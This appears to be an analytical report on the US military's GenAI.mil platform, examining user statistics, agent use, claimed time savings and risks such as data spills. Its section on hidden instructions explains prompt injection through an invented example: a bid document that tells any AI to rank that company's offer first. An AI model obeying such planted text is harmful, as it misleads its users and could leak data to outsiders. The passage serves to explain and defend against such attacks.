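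Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He was defending his own decision and gave no measurements, so his account is weak evidence about the models' quality. It is better evidence that the military can replace one company's model with another's in a demanding system within about half a year.

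He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whether or not it had quarreled with the company behind it. If that model had been Gemini and Google had fallen behind its competitors, he said, troops would have been stuck with an inferior tool in an industry where the leader can change every month.

This is a good argument, and the dispute with Anthropic supports it in a way Michael didn't mention. A supplier's terms are much harder to refuse when there is no substitute. If the Pentagon had already had two or three models on its classified networks in February, it could have declined Anthropic's conditions and used another model, with less reason to threaten anyone.

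GenAI.mil, which Michael's own department ran, did not follow the advice at first and depended entirely on Gemini for almost nine months. With three companies now on the site, a failure or price rise at one matters less. But excluding Claude leaves one fewer alternative, and it was excluded for a reason unrelated to how well it worked.

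## What the count of 1.1 million users measures

The figure of 1.1 million counts unique users of GenAI.mil when Gemini was the only model available, so it doesn't measure demand for ChatGPT. An official told DefenseScoop on February 2, 2026 that the site had had "1.1 million unique users" to date, a week before the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join it. The Department of War wrote in its February 9 press release that the site had "surpassed one million unique users". Breaking Defense put the 1.1 million directly under a headline about ChatGPT, in a sentence that also named Grok and Gemini, so readers could easily mistake it for the audience of all three models.

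### Total, weekly and daily users

A unique user is a person counted once, no matter how often they return. The count depends on the period it covers.

In a hypothetical office of ten people who have had a chatbot for four weeks, two use it every working day. Three use it once a week, one on Mondays, one on Wednesdays and one on Fridays. Another three try it once in the first week and don't use it again, and the last two never open it.

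| Period | Unique users | Share of the office |
|---|---|---|
| All four weeks | 8 | 80% |
| The fourth week | 5 | 50% |
| Tuesday of the fourth week | 2 | 20% |

All three rows are correct counts of unique users. The four-week total cannot fall, because it still includes the three people who lost interest and would also include anyone who had since left the job. The Pentagon's 1.1 million is this kind of total, since the official gave it as the number "to date".

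### The figures from February to September

Officials have updated the number often but have not always described it the same way. The dates below show when each remark was made or, for written sources, when the source was published.

| Date (2026) | Figure | Who gave it | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 1.1 million | A Pentagon official | "Unique users" to date |
| April 23 | More than 1.2 million | Jacob Glassman, a research and engineering official | "Discrete users" |
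| May 14 | Over 1.2 million | Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO | Users |
| May 19 | 1.4 million | Emil Michael | People who "have used" the tools |
| May 22 | 1.3 million | Michael's office | Users, who had sent 57 million prompts |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | Michael | People "using AI every day" |
| June 23 | Over 1.6 million | The CDAO | People who "have used" the site |
| June 30 | Almost 1.7 million | Stanley | Users |
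| August 13 | 1.7 million | Joshua Marcuse of Google | "Active users" |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | James Mazol, deputy undersecretary | People who "have used" the site |
| September 24 | More than 2 million | Stanley | Users "in one week" |

The figures given in May rose and then fell. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) gave a House subcommittee a total of over 1.2 million. Five days later, Michael told senators it was 1.4 million, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). Three days after that, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million, citing a LinkedIn post from Michael's own office.

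A running total can't fall, so at least one of these numbers was out of date or rounded up. Stanley's was probably out of date, since officials prepare written testimony in advance and Glassman had given the same figure three weeks earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Michael may have rounded up, or his office may have posted an old count. Any of the published totals could therefore be off by 100,000 or more, which matters little over several months but makes week-to-week comparisons useless.

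A smaller discrepancy appears at the end of June. Kelley reported Stanley's total as almost 1.7 million, while *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) gives it as 1.7 million.

### How much of the workforce that is

The February count was 37% of the 3 million people the department usually says it employs, including contractors. In May, Michael told senators that 1.4 million of 3 million people (47%) had used the tools. In June he gave 1.5 million out of a larger workforce of 3.5 million (43%), so the share fell while the number of users rose. Out of 3.5 million, the February share would be 31%.

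Marcuse, the director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, which supplied the first model, wrote in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) that 1.7 million users were more than 42% of "the total defense population". His figures imply a larger workforce still, of about 4 million people. The same 1.7 million would be 57% of 3 million or 49% of 3.5 million. The totals probably differ because the speakers included different groups of contractors and reservists.

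None of these shares fairly measures adoption among people who could use the site at work. Glassman told DefenseScoop that he didn't expect use to reach 100%, because the department has many mechanics and other people "turning wrenches". If 1 million of the 3 million people rarely worked at a computer, the February count would be up to 55% of the other 2 million.

### How fast the total grew

GenAI.mil gained about 20,000 users a day in the 55 days from its launch to February 2. From then until the start of July, it gained about 4,000 a day.

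Growth slowed most between February 2 and April 23, when the total rose by only a little over 100,000, or somewhat more than 1,200 people a day. It then rose by nearly 500,000 in less than ten weeks, about 7,000 a day. Staff had begun building their own agents on the site that spring, which may have given people who had not been interested in a chatbot a reason to log in. The April count could also have been out of date, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

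User growth seems to have nearly stopped over the summer. The total was almost 1.7 million at the end of June and about 1.7 million at the end of August. But existing users apparently stayed active. CDO Magazine reported 6.9 million uploaded documents by late May, an average of about 42,000 a day since the launch. Marcuse wrote in August that users had processed more than 11 million. If both counts measure the same thing, users added about 49,000 documents a day between those dates.

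The number of uploaded documents is some of the best public evidence of continued use, because uploading a document takes more intent than opening a page. But it is a total, so a few offices with large archives could account for much of it.

### Whether 1.5 million people use it every day

Michael made his strongest claim on June 12, when he said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were now "using AI every day" (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). The number of prompts makes this very unlikely.

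A prompt is one message from a user to the model. The 57 million prompts reported in May came to about 44 for each of the 1.3 million users. Most of those users had joined by early February, so they had averaged fewer than three prompts a week since then. A short exchange can easily take three or four prompts, because people ask for changes to the first answer, so the average user was probably having about one conversation a week.

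Staff sent roughly 350,000 prompts a day over the 164 days from the launch to May 22, or about 480,000 per weekday if they sent none on weekends. The average number of weekday users can't have been higher than about 480,000, and it would have been that high only if each person sent one prompt a day. If each person sent four, the average would be about 120,000 users.

If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million prompts in 38 days. At three prompts a day each, they would have taken less than two weeks.

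Michael spoke three weeks after the prompt count came out, and use in June may have been well above the average since December. If daily prompts had risen steadily from zero at the launch, they would have reached about 700,000 a day by late May, twice the average but less than half the number needed for one prompt per person.

Michael almost certainly gave the running total of users and added "every day" loosely. His 1.5 million falls between the counts of people who "have used" the site in his Senate testimony (1.4 million) and in the CDAO's announcement 11 days after his speech (1.6 million). He could also have been counting other AI tools, since he said "AI" and not "GenAI.mil".

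DefenseScoop quoted the remark in full but wrote in its headline only that 1.5 million people use the site. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, wrote that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million "daily users". Marcuse's term "active users" creates a similar problem because it normally means people who have used a service recently.

*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports a more believable estimate, which Mazol gave at a conference in September. He said that 1.7 million people had used the site and that about half a million of them "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day". Half a million is a third of Michael's number, even though Mazol spoke three months later, when two more models were available.

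If even half a million people each sent one prompt every weekday, their combined prompts would slightly exceed the average for all users up to May. So either use increased considerably over the summer, or Mazol's "pretty much every day" includes people who log in a few times a week. His wording was cautious, and he did not define a power user more precisely.

### The 2 million users in one week

Two days after Mazol's speech, Graham reported in a headline that GenAI.mil "saw more than 2 million users in one week". That is more than the all-time total Mazol had just given and at least 300,000 more than the total at the end of August, even though the number of users in one week can't be larger than the all-time total.

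Fast growth is one possible explanation, since people who disliked Gemini or preferred ChatGPT at home now had a reason to try the site. An increase of 300,000 in a little over three weeks would require about 13,000 new users a day, a slower rate than in the first eight weeks. Another possible explanation is that Mazol repeated a total from the summer, as Stanley seems to have done in his May testimony.

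Those 300,000 newcomers would be enough only if every earlier user also came back in the same week, including people who had tried Gemini once in December, were on leave or had left the department. If half of the 1.7 million returned, the site would have needed about 1.15 million newcomers to reach 2 million. It took eight weeks to attract that many at the start, when Hegseth's order was new and there were posters on the Pentagon's walls.

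A different way of counting seems more likely. Officials might have added up the users of each model, so someone who tried Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok would count three times. They might have counted visits. In the office of ten, the two daily users and three weekly ones make 13 visits in the fourth week, although there are only five of them. Or "in one week" might mean that the running total passed 2 million during that week.

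Any of these would fit half a million daily users better than a true weekly audience of 2 million would. The last would still mean that the site had grown quickly since August and that Mazol's total was out of date. The September numbers are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's arrival brought in 300,000 people, though it probably brought in some.

### The starting point of 80,000

Officials often compare these totals with the 80,000 people they say previously used generative AI in the department. On that basis, the number of users had grown about 19-fold by June. The comparison depends on what the 80,000 figure measures and when it was recorded.

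Michael dated the figure to December 2025. Mazol said it was the number "when we came in in the second Trump administration", which would be January 2025, and described the tools those people had as "homebrew, bespoke models". Constantin described it as the number of users GenAI.mil had at launch, which neither official had said.

Michael's date is hard to reconcile with the earlier use of the older chatbots. More than 700,000 people had used the Air Force's NIPRGPT by the time GenAI.mil replaced it, nearly nine times his figure for the whole department. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, discussed the adoption of NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT four months before GenAI.mil opened. So 80,000 can't be the number of people who had ever used such a tool by December. It could be the number who used one on a typical day or week, but then Michael was comparing regular users before the launch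 with total users after it.

Mazol's date makes more sense. By January 2025, NIPRGPT had been open for only about seven months, and 80,000 could have been everyone who had tried it. If so, much of the growth that officials attribute to GenAI.mil happened on the older tools during 2025.

The choice of baseline changes the size of the achievement:

| Before GenAI.mil | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|
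| 80,000, as Michael used it | 1.5 million total users | 19 times |
| 80,000, if they were regular users | 500,000 near-daily users | 6 times |
| 700,000 total users of NIPRGPT | 1.7 million total users | 2.4 times |

The last row compares figures that measure the same thing, although it leaves out people who previously used only CamoGPT or Ask Sage. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that the Army was keeping CamoGPT and a separate service-wide AI workspace, so GenAI.mil's total also excludes soldiers who use only those.

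An increase of 2.4 times is still impressive. NIPRGPT took up to 18 months to reach 700,000 people, while GenAI.mil passed a million in less than two months. Some of that speed came from better access, since the Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks.

### What an order to log in does to the count

In an email published by Joint Base San Antonio, Hegseth told staff to start using GenAI.mil and called its launch "a giant step toward mass AI adoption". If the goal is for as many people as possible to try AI, a running total of unique users is a reasonable way to track progress.

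But the order makes the total weaker evidence that people find the site helpful. Someone who logs in once because a supervisor asked and never returns counts as much as someone who uses it for hours every day. If the head of the imaginary office told all ten people to log in, the total would rise from eight to ten, but the number of people using the chatbot on a Tuesday could stay at two.

In April, Glassman said of the department's staff, "We're encouraging them to use it, they're pressurized to use it," and he told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything in GenAI.mil. The rapid growth up to February and slow growth over the next eleven weeks would fit many people logging in to follow an order or satisfy their curiosity. The same pattern could also occur if a useful new tool reached its keenest users first, so the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two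 explanations.

The department could do so with records that ordinary web services keep. The most basic measure would be how many people sent at least one prompt in a given day, week and month, defined the same way each time. Counting prompts instead of logins would leave out people who only opened the page. The median number of prompts per user would also be more informative than the average of 44, which a small group of heavy users can pull up. For example, if 300,000 people had sent 50 million of the 57 million prompts, the other million would have averaged seven each over more than five months.

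Retention would be the best test of whether the order led to regular use. The department could report how many of the people who first used the site in December, when the pressure to log in was new, sent a prompt in June and again in September. Breaking the figures down by job type would show whether the people who stopped were mechanics with little use for a chatbot or office staff who had tried it on their paperwork and gone back to doing it themselves.

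## What staff do with the platform and what it is worth

Most of the work people have described doing on GenAI.mil is paperwork, from emails to military orders. People told DefenseScoop that some staff used commercial chatbots for this work before the site opened. Six months after the launch, Emil Michael's first example of its use was writing a job description.

### Procedures, training plans, awards and contracts

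The infantry corporal who wrote standard operating procedures, the steps his company follows for recurring jobs, valued Gemini for including points he had missed. He didn't say it saved him time, and it may not have saved much, since he had to write an outline and proofread the draft. But a procedure that includes a step someone would have forgotten helps the whole company as long as it's in use, and counting hours saved wouldn't measure that benefit.

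The reservist's 60-day training plans had a different weakness, a lack of doctrinal terms, which have fixed meanings in military manuals. In Army doctrine, to "seize" a bridge is to take it by force, while to "secure" it is to protect it from enemy action. A plan that uses either word in its everyday sense could have soldiers practicing the wrong task. The reservist could spot the problem because he knew the terms. Uploading the relevant manual with the request would probably have helped.

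Award packages suit a language model well because the supervisor supplies the facts, the format rarely changes, and the writing mostly involves turning rough notes into formal sentences. Contracting papers also repeat a lot of text, but a missing delivery date can cause a legal dispute after both sides sign. Google's Jim Kelly wrote in *Gemini for Government* (2026) that teams were using Gemini for first drafts of white papers and "acquisition frameworks". DefenseScoop published a photograph of a contracting officer at Fort Hood using generative AI for contract support, but the caption doesn't identify the documents.

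Some of the people who spoke to DefenseScoop in December worried that troops would never learn to write such things themselves. That could become a problem, because a sergeant needs to know what a good performance review looks like to judge a draft from Gemini, and learns this partly by writing bad ones and having someone correct them.

### A report to Congress in five hours

The best-known claim about time saved on GenAI.mil is that a report to Congress now takes five hours instead of 200. It comes from Michael's talk in Washington on June 12, 2026. In the Hudson Institute's transcript, he speaks as an imagined employee who must report to Congress every year "on this thing". The employee uploads all the papers to the site and has it draft a report that "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time".

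Michael didn't name a report, mention anyone timing one, or say who checked the draft. The moderator then asked about false answers and whether staff were still engaged if they outsourced their work to a model. Michael replied that there are risks in everything, and talked about training and written policies.

News coverage made the remark sound more like a result. Constantin wrote that work that once took 200 hours "can now be completed in five". Rogelberg (2026) was more skeptical about quality in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. The department did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment.

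Jacob Glassman, the research and engineering official, gave a better account of an actual report in April. He said he had told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report it owed Congress. The team came back about a week later and called it "the best report we've written in the past five years", according to DefenseScoop. He didn't identify the report either, and the praise came from the people who had written it. Even one person working on it full time for that week would have spent about 40 hours, which could still be a large saving but is eight times Michael's figure.

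The two numbers may also measure different things. Writing is only part of the work on an official report, because someone has to get figures from other offices, check them and send the text through several layers of approval. Here is how 200 hours might divide up in an invented case:

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting figures from other offices | 70 | 70 |
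| Writing the draft | 60 | 5 |
| Checking the draft | 20 | 35 |
| Review and approval | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 160 |

The draft takes five hours, as Michael said, but the report takes 160 hours. Checking takes longer in the second column because staff didn't write the text and have to trace each figure to its source.

An Army team had a similar experience with a different tool. Major Daniel Bader's group won a 2025 competition at the Army Test and Evaluation Command with software that writes first drafts of evaluation plans. Bader writes in *Solving The Wrong Problem* (2026) that the software worked well and made early drafting more efficient, but the workflow around it stayed the same. He came to doubt that the team had been working on the right problem.

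A fair test of the Congress claim would randomly assign several recurring reports to teams with or without GenAI.mil. Each team would log all the hours spent on its report, including other offices' time on corrections. Both groups could start from last year's report, since reusing old text saves time with or without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used AI would then grade the reports and count the errors.

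Glassman told DefenseScoop there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. He's right about the department as a whole, but the gains are easier to measure for a report that has a deadline, a known author and last year's version on file.

Even if the claim were true of every report, the total saving would be modest for an organization this size. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, according to government auditors cited by Rogelberg. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, the working time of roughly 140 people. Small savings on emails and memos could add up to much more, because so many people write them.

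### How a written instruction becomes an agent

On March 10, 2026, Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets GenAI.mil users build agents without programming. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggested using it for after-action reports, which record what went well or badly during an exercise or operation, and for analyzing financial data. Kelly's examples included award submissions.

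Suppose a supervisor in a maintenance unit writes about twenty award recommendations a year. She opens Agent Designer and types what she wants: "Turn my notes into a recommendation for an achievement medal. Follow the format in the attached examples. Don't add any accomplishment that isn't in the notes, and list anything that's missing." The tool is a chatbot, so it can ask her how long the text should be or who will read it, and it then sets up the agent from her answers.

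Next she uploads the awards regulation and two recommendations that the commander approved last year. She can also save a starting prompt, such as "Draft a recommendation from these notes", for people who don't know what to type. Before anyone else uses the agent, she should try it on an old award and compare its draft with the version the commander signed.

When a colleague later opens the agent and pastes in notes about a mechanic, the software adds the supervisor's saved instructions and the relevant passages from her documents. Gemini receives all of this as one long request and writes the draft, which the colleague checks against the notes and submits. The agent is reusable because the software saves the supervisor's material and sends it again each time, not because the model has learned anything about awards.

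An agent like this is close to a chatbot that keeps one set of instructions. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works on training at the military's personnel recovery agency, described its limits in *Improved but incomplete*, an opinion piece published in DefenseScoop in the spring. He had built an agent that produced a news briefing every morning, but it couldn't email the briefing to him or his team. It could use public sources and uploaded files but couldn't access his email or SharePoint, the Microsoft system many offices use for shared documents.

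Schaeffer also found sharing an agent awkward. The department had promised that staff could share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment", but he had to add each colleague by name, and they had to find the agent in a menu. The site also could not produce a spreadsheet file. Someone who uploaded survey results and wanted them in Excel had to copy the text and build the table by hand. This limits what Agent Designer can do for the department's budget staff.

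### How many agents are in regular use

An official told Breaking Defense that, by mid-April, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). A session is one person using one agent once. Staff were then averaging about 180,000 sessions a week.

This averages fewer than two sessions per agent per week, and most agents probably get fewer than that average. Breaking Defense noted that a popular agent may have thousands of sessions a week while another is used once by one person. If fifty popular agents had 2,000 sessions each, they would account for 100,000 of the weekly total, and the rest would average less than one session a week.

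The figures also limit how many agents could have been in regular use. An agent that someone uses every weekday has at least five sessions a week, so at most 36,000 of the 103,000 agents could have been used that often, and only if nobody used the others. The real number was almost certainly much lower. Even if every session that week had involved a different person, only about 15% of the site's users at the time would have used an agent.

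Weekly use may already have been falling. The official gave these figures less than five weeks after the tool became available, and 1.1 million sessions over five weeks would average 220,000 a week, more than the current rate. Many people probably built an agent to see how it worked, tried it a few times and stopped. But the official could have calculated the average over a slightly longer period, which would explain the difference even if use had not fallen.

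By late June the number of agents had grown to "hundreds of thousands", according to the CDAO, which didn't update its count of sessions. The total includes abandoned agents, just as a total of unique users includes people who have stopped using the platform. Frequent job changes make this worse, because an agent built around one person's habits may be of little use to a successor. AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, a sponsored article about Google's work on the site, raised this problem and suggested designing agents around standard jobs instead.

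The agents that people do use seem to be mostly for clerical work. The official said the popular ones draft after-action reports and "staff estimates", which set out what an operation would require. Jonathan Hudgins, who works for Google and is a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, told AFCEA that the uses he sees are generally administrative and low risk, and that people still review the output. An agent can be worthwhile even if it barely shows up in the weekly figures. For example, one that a supervisor opens twenty times a year for awards could save her at least the hour she spent building it.

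### The move of GAMECHANGER and the training of units

Schaeffer's complaint that agents could use only public or uploaded documents became less serious on June 26, at least for policy questions, when the CDAO connected Gemini to the policy documents in GAMECHANGER. The CDAO closed the old application at the same time, although the replacement was still a beta. It expected full capability later in the summer.

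The old tool was mainly a search engine. Suppose an employee in a personnel office is rewriting the office's telework rules and needs to know which department policies apply. With a search engine, she has to read and compare the documents herself. Gemini can find the relevant passages, compare them and draft a summary in one conversation, but the summary may leave out a directive that the software failed to retrieve. A list of search results shows everything that matched, so she would want both the list and the summary when missing one document matters.

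The CDAO said GAMECHANGER was already often cutting research time "from months down to hours", so GenAI.mil did not create that saving. The move may help more people find the documents, since they no longer have to know that a separate application exists. The office also said GenAI.mil was cutting many tasks from months to days, but it did not name any of them.

The department has also tried to make the site more useful through training. The CDAO announced the GenAI.mil Task Force in May (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). Task force experts have worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the division's parent headquarters at Fort Bragg, the XVIII Airborne Corps. In July, task force members went to Pearl Harbor to teach Pacific Fleet sailors how to build agents.

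This seems better suited to the problem than the hour-long sessions with Google that Michael described in June. An hour is enough to learn the basics of the interface. An expert who spends time with a unit can watch how it puts together a weekly readiness report, notice that two clerks type the same numbers into different forms, and build something that removes the duplication. But a small team can't do this for three million people. Training in the National Guard depends on the individual states, according to NGAUS, the Guard's professional association, so the help a soldier gets may depend on where they serve.

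### Twenty minutes at home

In September, ten days after ChatGPT and Grok arrived, a US official warned against overselling the department's progress. The official pays for Claude at home and told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. "I can't build agents," the official said, adding that there was no way to have GenAI.mil "inside my inbox" and no API access, which would let other software send requests to a model directly.

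By then, staff had built hundreds of thousands of agents on the site, and the task force had been teaching sailors to build them seven weeks earlier. The official may not have known about Agent Designer, but there is a better explanation, because someone who pays for Claude, wants an API and has a clear idea of what to do with it sounds more like an experienced user.

The word "agent" covers very different products. Someone who uses current commercial tools would expect an agent to read a morning's email, find the attachments it needs, update a spreadsheet, write the replies and save them for approval. Schaeffer's agent could write a briefing but not deliver it. Anyone could build an agent on GenAI.mil by Google's standard, but the official couldn't build one that does what those commercial tools do. The other complaint, about the inbox, supports this reading because a customized chatbot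 would need access to email, among other things, to carry out a task from start to finish.

The statement about the API is harder to reconcile. Schaeffer wrote in the spring that the department had released one but that it often failed to connect to developers' applications. The official may not have had permission to use it, or may have tried it and concluded that it didn't work. The department may also have withdrawn it by September.

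The estimate of 20 minutes against four hours deserves the same skepticism as Michael's. It implies that the official works twelve times as fast at home, but nobody timed the work or said what it was, and people probably choose different tasks for a Sunday afternoon than for the office. "Government systems" also includes more than GenAI.mil. Slow computers, blocked websites and programs that don't share data would waste time even if GenAI.mil had the best model available.

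The gap may be due less to the models than to how well they connect to other software. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash available on GenAI.mil on the day of its public release, Hudgins told AFCEA. But an employee who has to copy text from an email, paste it into a chat and copy the answer back can lose much of the time the model saves. This is a minor nuisance for one long document, but for forty short emails it may take longer than answering them without the model.

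Another official Vincent spoke to at the same conference was more enthusiastic, using AI for "anything I can" and telling staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. The rule was partly meant to make them learn, which is sensible, since people rarely find out what a tool is good for without trying it. But like Hegseth's order to log in, it also produces use that is little evidence of the site's value.

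### What measured studies show

No one appears to have published a study measuring how much time GenAI.mil saves or how good the resulting work is, and most of the published numbers that look like measurements are calculations. Constantin noted in June that the Pentagon had not disclosed any error rates, accuracy figures or internal quality assessment.

The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* credited an Army tool other than GenAI.mil with saving 50,000 hours on job descriptions, "or 5.7 years". The Army got this figure by multiplying 300,000 descriptions by ten minutes each. If the true saving were five minutes, or if checking took up half the time saved, the total would fall to 25,000 hours. The conversion to years counts every hour of the day and night. In ordinary working time, 50,000 hours is about 25 years.

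*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a report from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, puts potential productivity gains at up to 17%. It draws on studies, mostly from 2023, of civilian workers such as consultants and programmers. In one study, doctors using GPT-4 took longer per case, and the Mack Institute suggested that fewer errors might make up for this in the long run. A figure like 17% therefore depends heavily on such judgments.

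British government offices provide closer comparisons. In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service ran a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. These savings are participants' own estimates, which may not subtract the time they spent fixing drafts.

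The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller pilot over the same months, with 1,000 Copilot licenses, and published its evaluation in 2025. About 70% of the licenses went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The study was more useful because researchers also watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot. Those who had it summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better, though they saved very little time on emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no solid evidence that the time they saved had made it more productive.

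The British results probably apply best to the tasks that GenAI.mil's users describe most often, such as summarizing a policy or drafting a memo, which are much the same in London as at the Pentagon. Today's models are far better than those of late 2024, so the poor Excel results in particular may be out of date. In other respects the British trials were an easier test. Copilot could already work inside email and office documents, which the official in September couldn't do. The participants were also office workers, many of them volunteers, while the US military has infantry soldiers and mechanics, for whom writing memos faster matters less.

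If the roughly half a million people who seem to use GenAI.mil almost every day each saved 26 minutes, the department would gain about 217,000 hours every working day. Slightly more than one such day would match a full year of Michael's savings on reports to Congress. But saved time doesn't automatically become useful work. Someone who saves five minutes on each of five emails may spend that time writing an unnecessary sixth, and making reports faster to write could encourage people to ask for more of them.

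The department also has to weigh the cost of computing against any time saved. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", according to Harper. A few heavy users can take up a lot of computing capacity. At the Hudson Institute event in June, Lockheed Martin's Shawn Venditti said he had spent $8,000 in two sessions with Anthropic's Fable model that week.

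Stanley wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job, which would lower running costs. A small, fast model is probably good enough to turn a supervisor's notes into an award recommendation, and larger models could be kept for work like comparing a dozen long contracts.

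## Leaks, planted instructions and false answers

GenAI.mil can cause harm even when the software works as designed. A user may type in a secret, combine harmless facts into one, upload a document with hidden instructions, or believe a wrong answer. The site's Level 5 accreditation and its separation from the companies' commercial services mainly limit the damage from a typed secret. They help much less with the other problems because they control where data is stored and who can reach it, not whether answers are correct.

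As of early December 2026, no case of leaks, planted instructions or false answers on GenAI.mil appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since the military has little reason to publicize them. In February, DefenseScoop called the Pentagon "broadly unforthcoming" about how it was resolving concerns such as data leaks.

### Data above the permitted level

Suppose an officer reads a secret plan on a classified computer, then asks ChatGPT Mil to help with a training schedule. To get a better schedule, he explains what the unit is preparing for and when. The military calls this a spill because he has put secret information on a system approved only for unclassified data, even though he hasn't copied a file and nothing in the prompt has a classification marking.

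Tyler Saltsman of EdgeRunner AI told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much context, including planning details, internal emails and tactics. The habit is hard to break because a model with more background usually writes a better draft.

The prompt may remain in the officer's saved conversations after he closes the window. If he put the same details into a shared project, colleagues without a clearance may read them. Security staff have to find every copy, including any in logs and backups, and work out who opened them.

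Isolation makes this easier, because all the copies should be inside a government environment and outside the companies' commercial training data. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uploaded contracting files marked for official use only to the public version of ChatGPT. Monitoring software detected the uploads in early August and sent repeated alerts, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. An expert quoted in ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) pointed out that nobody can fully verify what a public service keeps or reuses after such an upload.

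That agency's software could flag any sensitive file sent to a public chatbot. GenAI.mil is an approved destination, so monitoring software there would have to check the content itself, which is harder. It might stop a document with "SECRET" at the top of each page, but it would probably miss the officer's paraphrase. The department doesn't appear to have said whether the site scans prompts.

The main safeguard is therefore the officer himself, and the rules give him good reason to be careful. *Generative AI at the DoW*, a guide for service members by the law firm Tully Rinckey, warns that even paraphrasing classified tactics on the site may count as unauthorized disclosure. But someone who makes an honest mistake may keep quiet about it for fear of punishment, which delays the cleanup.

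### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

A secret can also appear on the site without anyone typing it in, because US classification rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something the separate facts don't.

A battalion's staff might upload four routine documents: a clinic's vaccination schedule, a list of canceled leave, an order for cold-weather boots and a contract for buses to an airfield. If someone then asks for a summary of what the battalion is doing next month, the model could combine them into a fairly accurate statement of where the unit is going and when.

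People could always compare documents by hand, but it took time and somebody had to suspect a connection. A reviewer can check twenty documents one at a time, but nobody will check all the combinations, which include 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A model that reads all twenty in one request may report a pattern nobody was looking for.

Level 5 doesn't prevent this, since each document is allowed on the site and the user may be entitled to read them all. Keeping files apart helps, because an office that connects every folder to the model for convenience gives it more facts to combine.

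The Mack Institute considered whether AI could help decide when a compilation should be classified. It concluded that the decision has too many steps and too much at stake to leave people out, and that any such tool would need significant testing first. People may not decide well either, because written classification guides can list only the dangerous combinations someone has anticipated, and the battalion's boots and buses are unlikely to be among them.

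In practice, the safeguard is that the person who asked for the summary reads it before sharing it and calls a security officer if it reveals more than the documents did. By then the summary is already in the chat history, so the office has to clean up a data spill.

### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text. Software can label which is which, but the model cannot always distinguish a user's request from a sentence in a file that looks like one. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection.

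A contracting officer might upload a dozen bids for generators and ask for a comparison. One bid could contain a line, unnoticeable to a human reader, that tells any AI system to rank that company's offer first. If the model follows the instruction, the officer gets a tidy comparison that ranks the wrong bid first.

In this case, an authorized user put permitted data on an accredited system, so the controls that keep intruders out have nothing to block. A web page the model finds through search can carry instructions in the same way. Google's restricted index probably makes this less likely, but a reputable page can still contain text that someone else planted.

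The damage depends on what the model can do. In a plain chat window, the model can mislead the user. If it can also open other files and send messages, it could pass information to an outsider while the user sees an ordinary answer.

GenAI.mil's limitations are useful here. Silas Schaeffer's agent couldn't read or send email, so a planted instruction couldn't make it do so. Connecting the site to staff inboxes would save a lot of time, but it would also let anyone who knew a user's address send text to the model.

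Vendors can train models to ignore planted instructions, and software can scan documents for them, but both methods miss some. It is safer to limit what an agent may do and to require a person's approval before it sends or deletes anything, because these measures don't depend on the model recognizing a planted instruction. However, people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

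OpenAI did not say in February how its safeguards in the model and the platform handle hidden instructions. The National Security Agency's tests may cover them, but the findings aren't public, and no test can include every file that three million people might upload. The contracting officer can at least check the model's ranking of the bids against the prices and delivery dates in the originals.

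### How often answers are wrong, and how often people believe them

GenAI.mil has no public error rates, so the closest evidence comes from other versions of the same products. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%.

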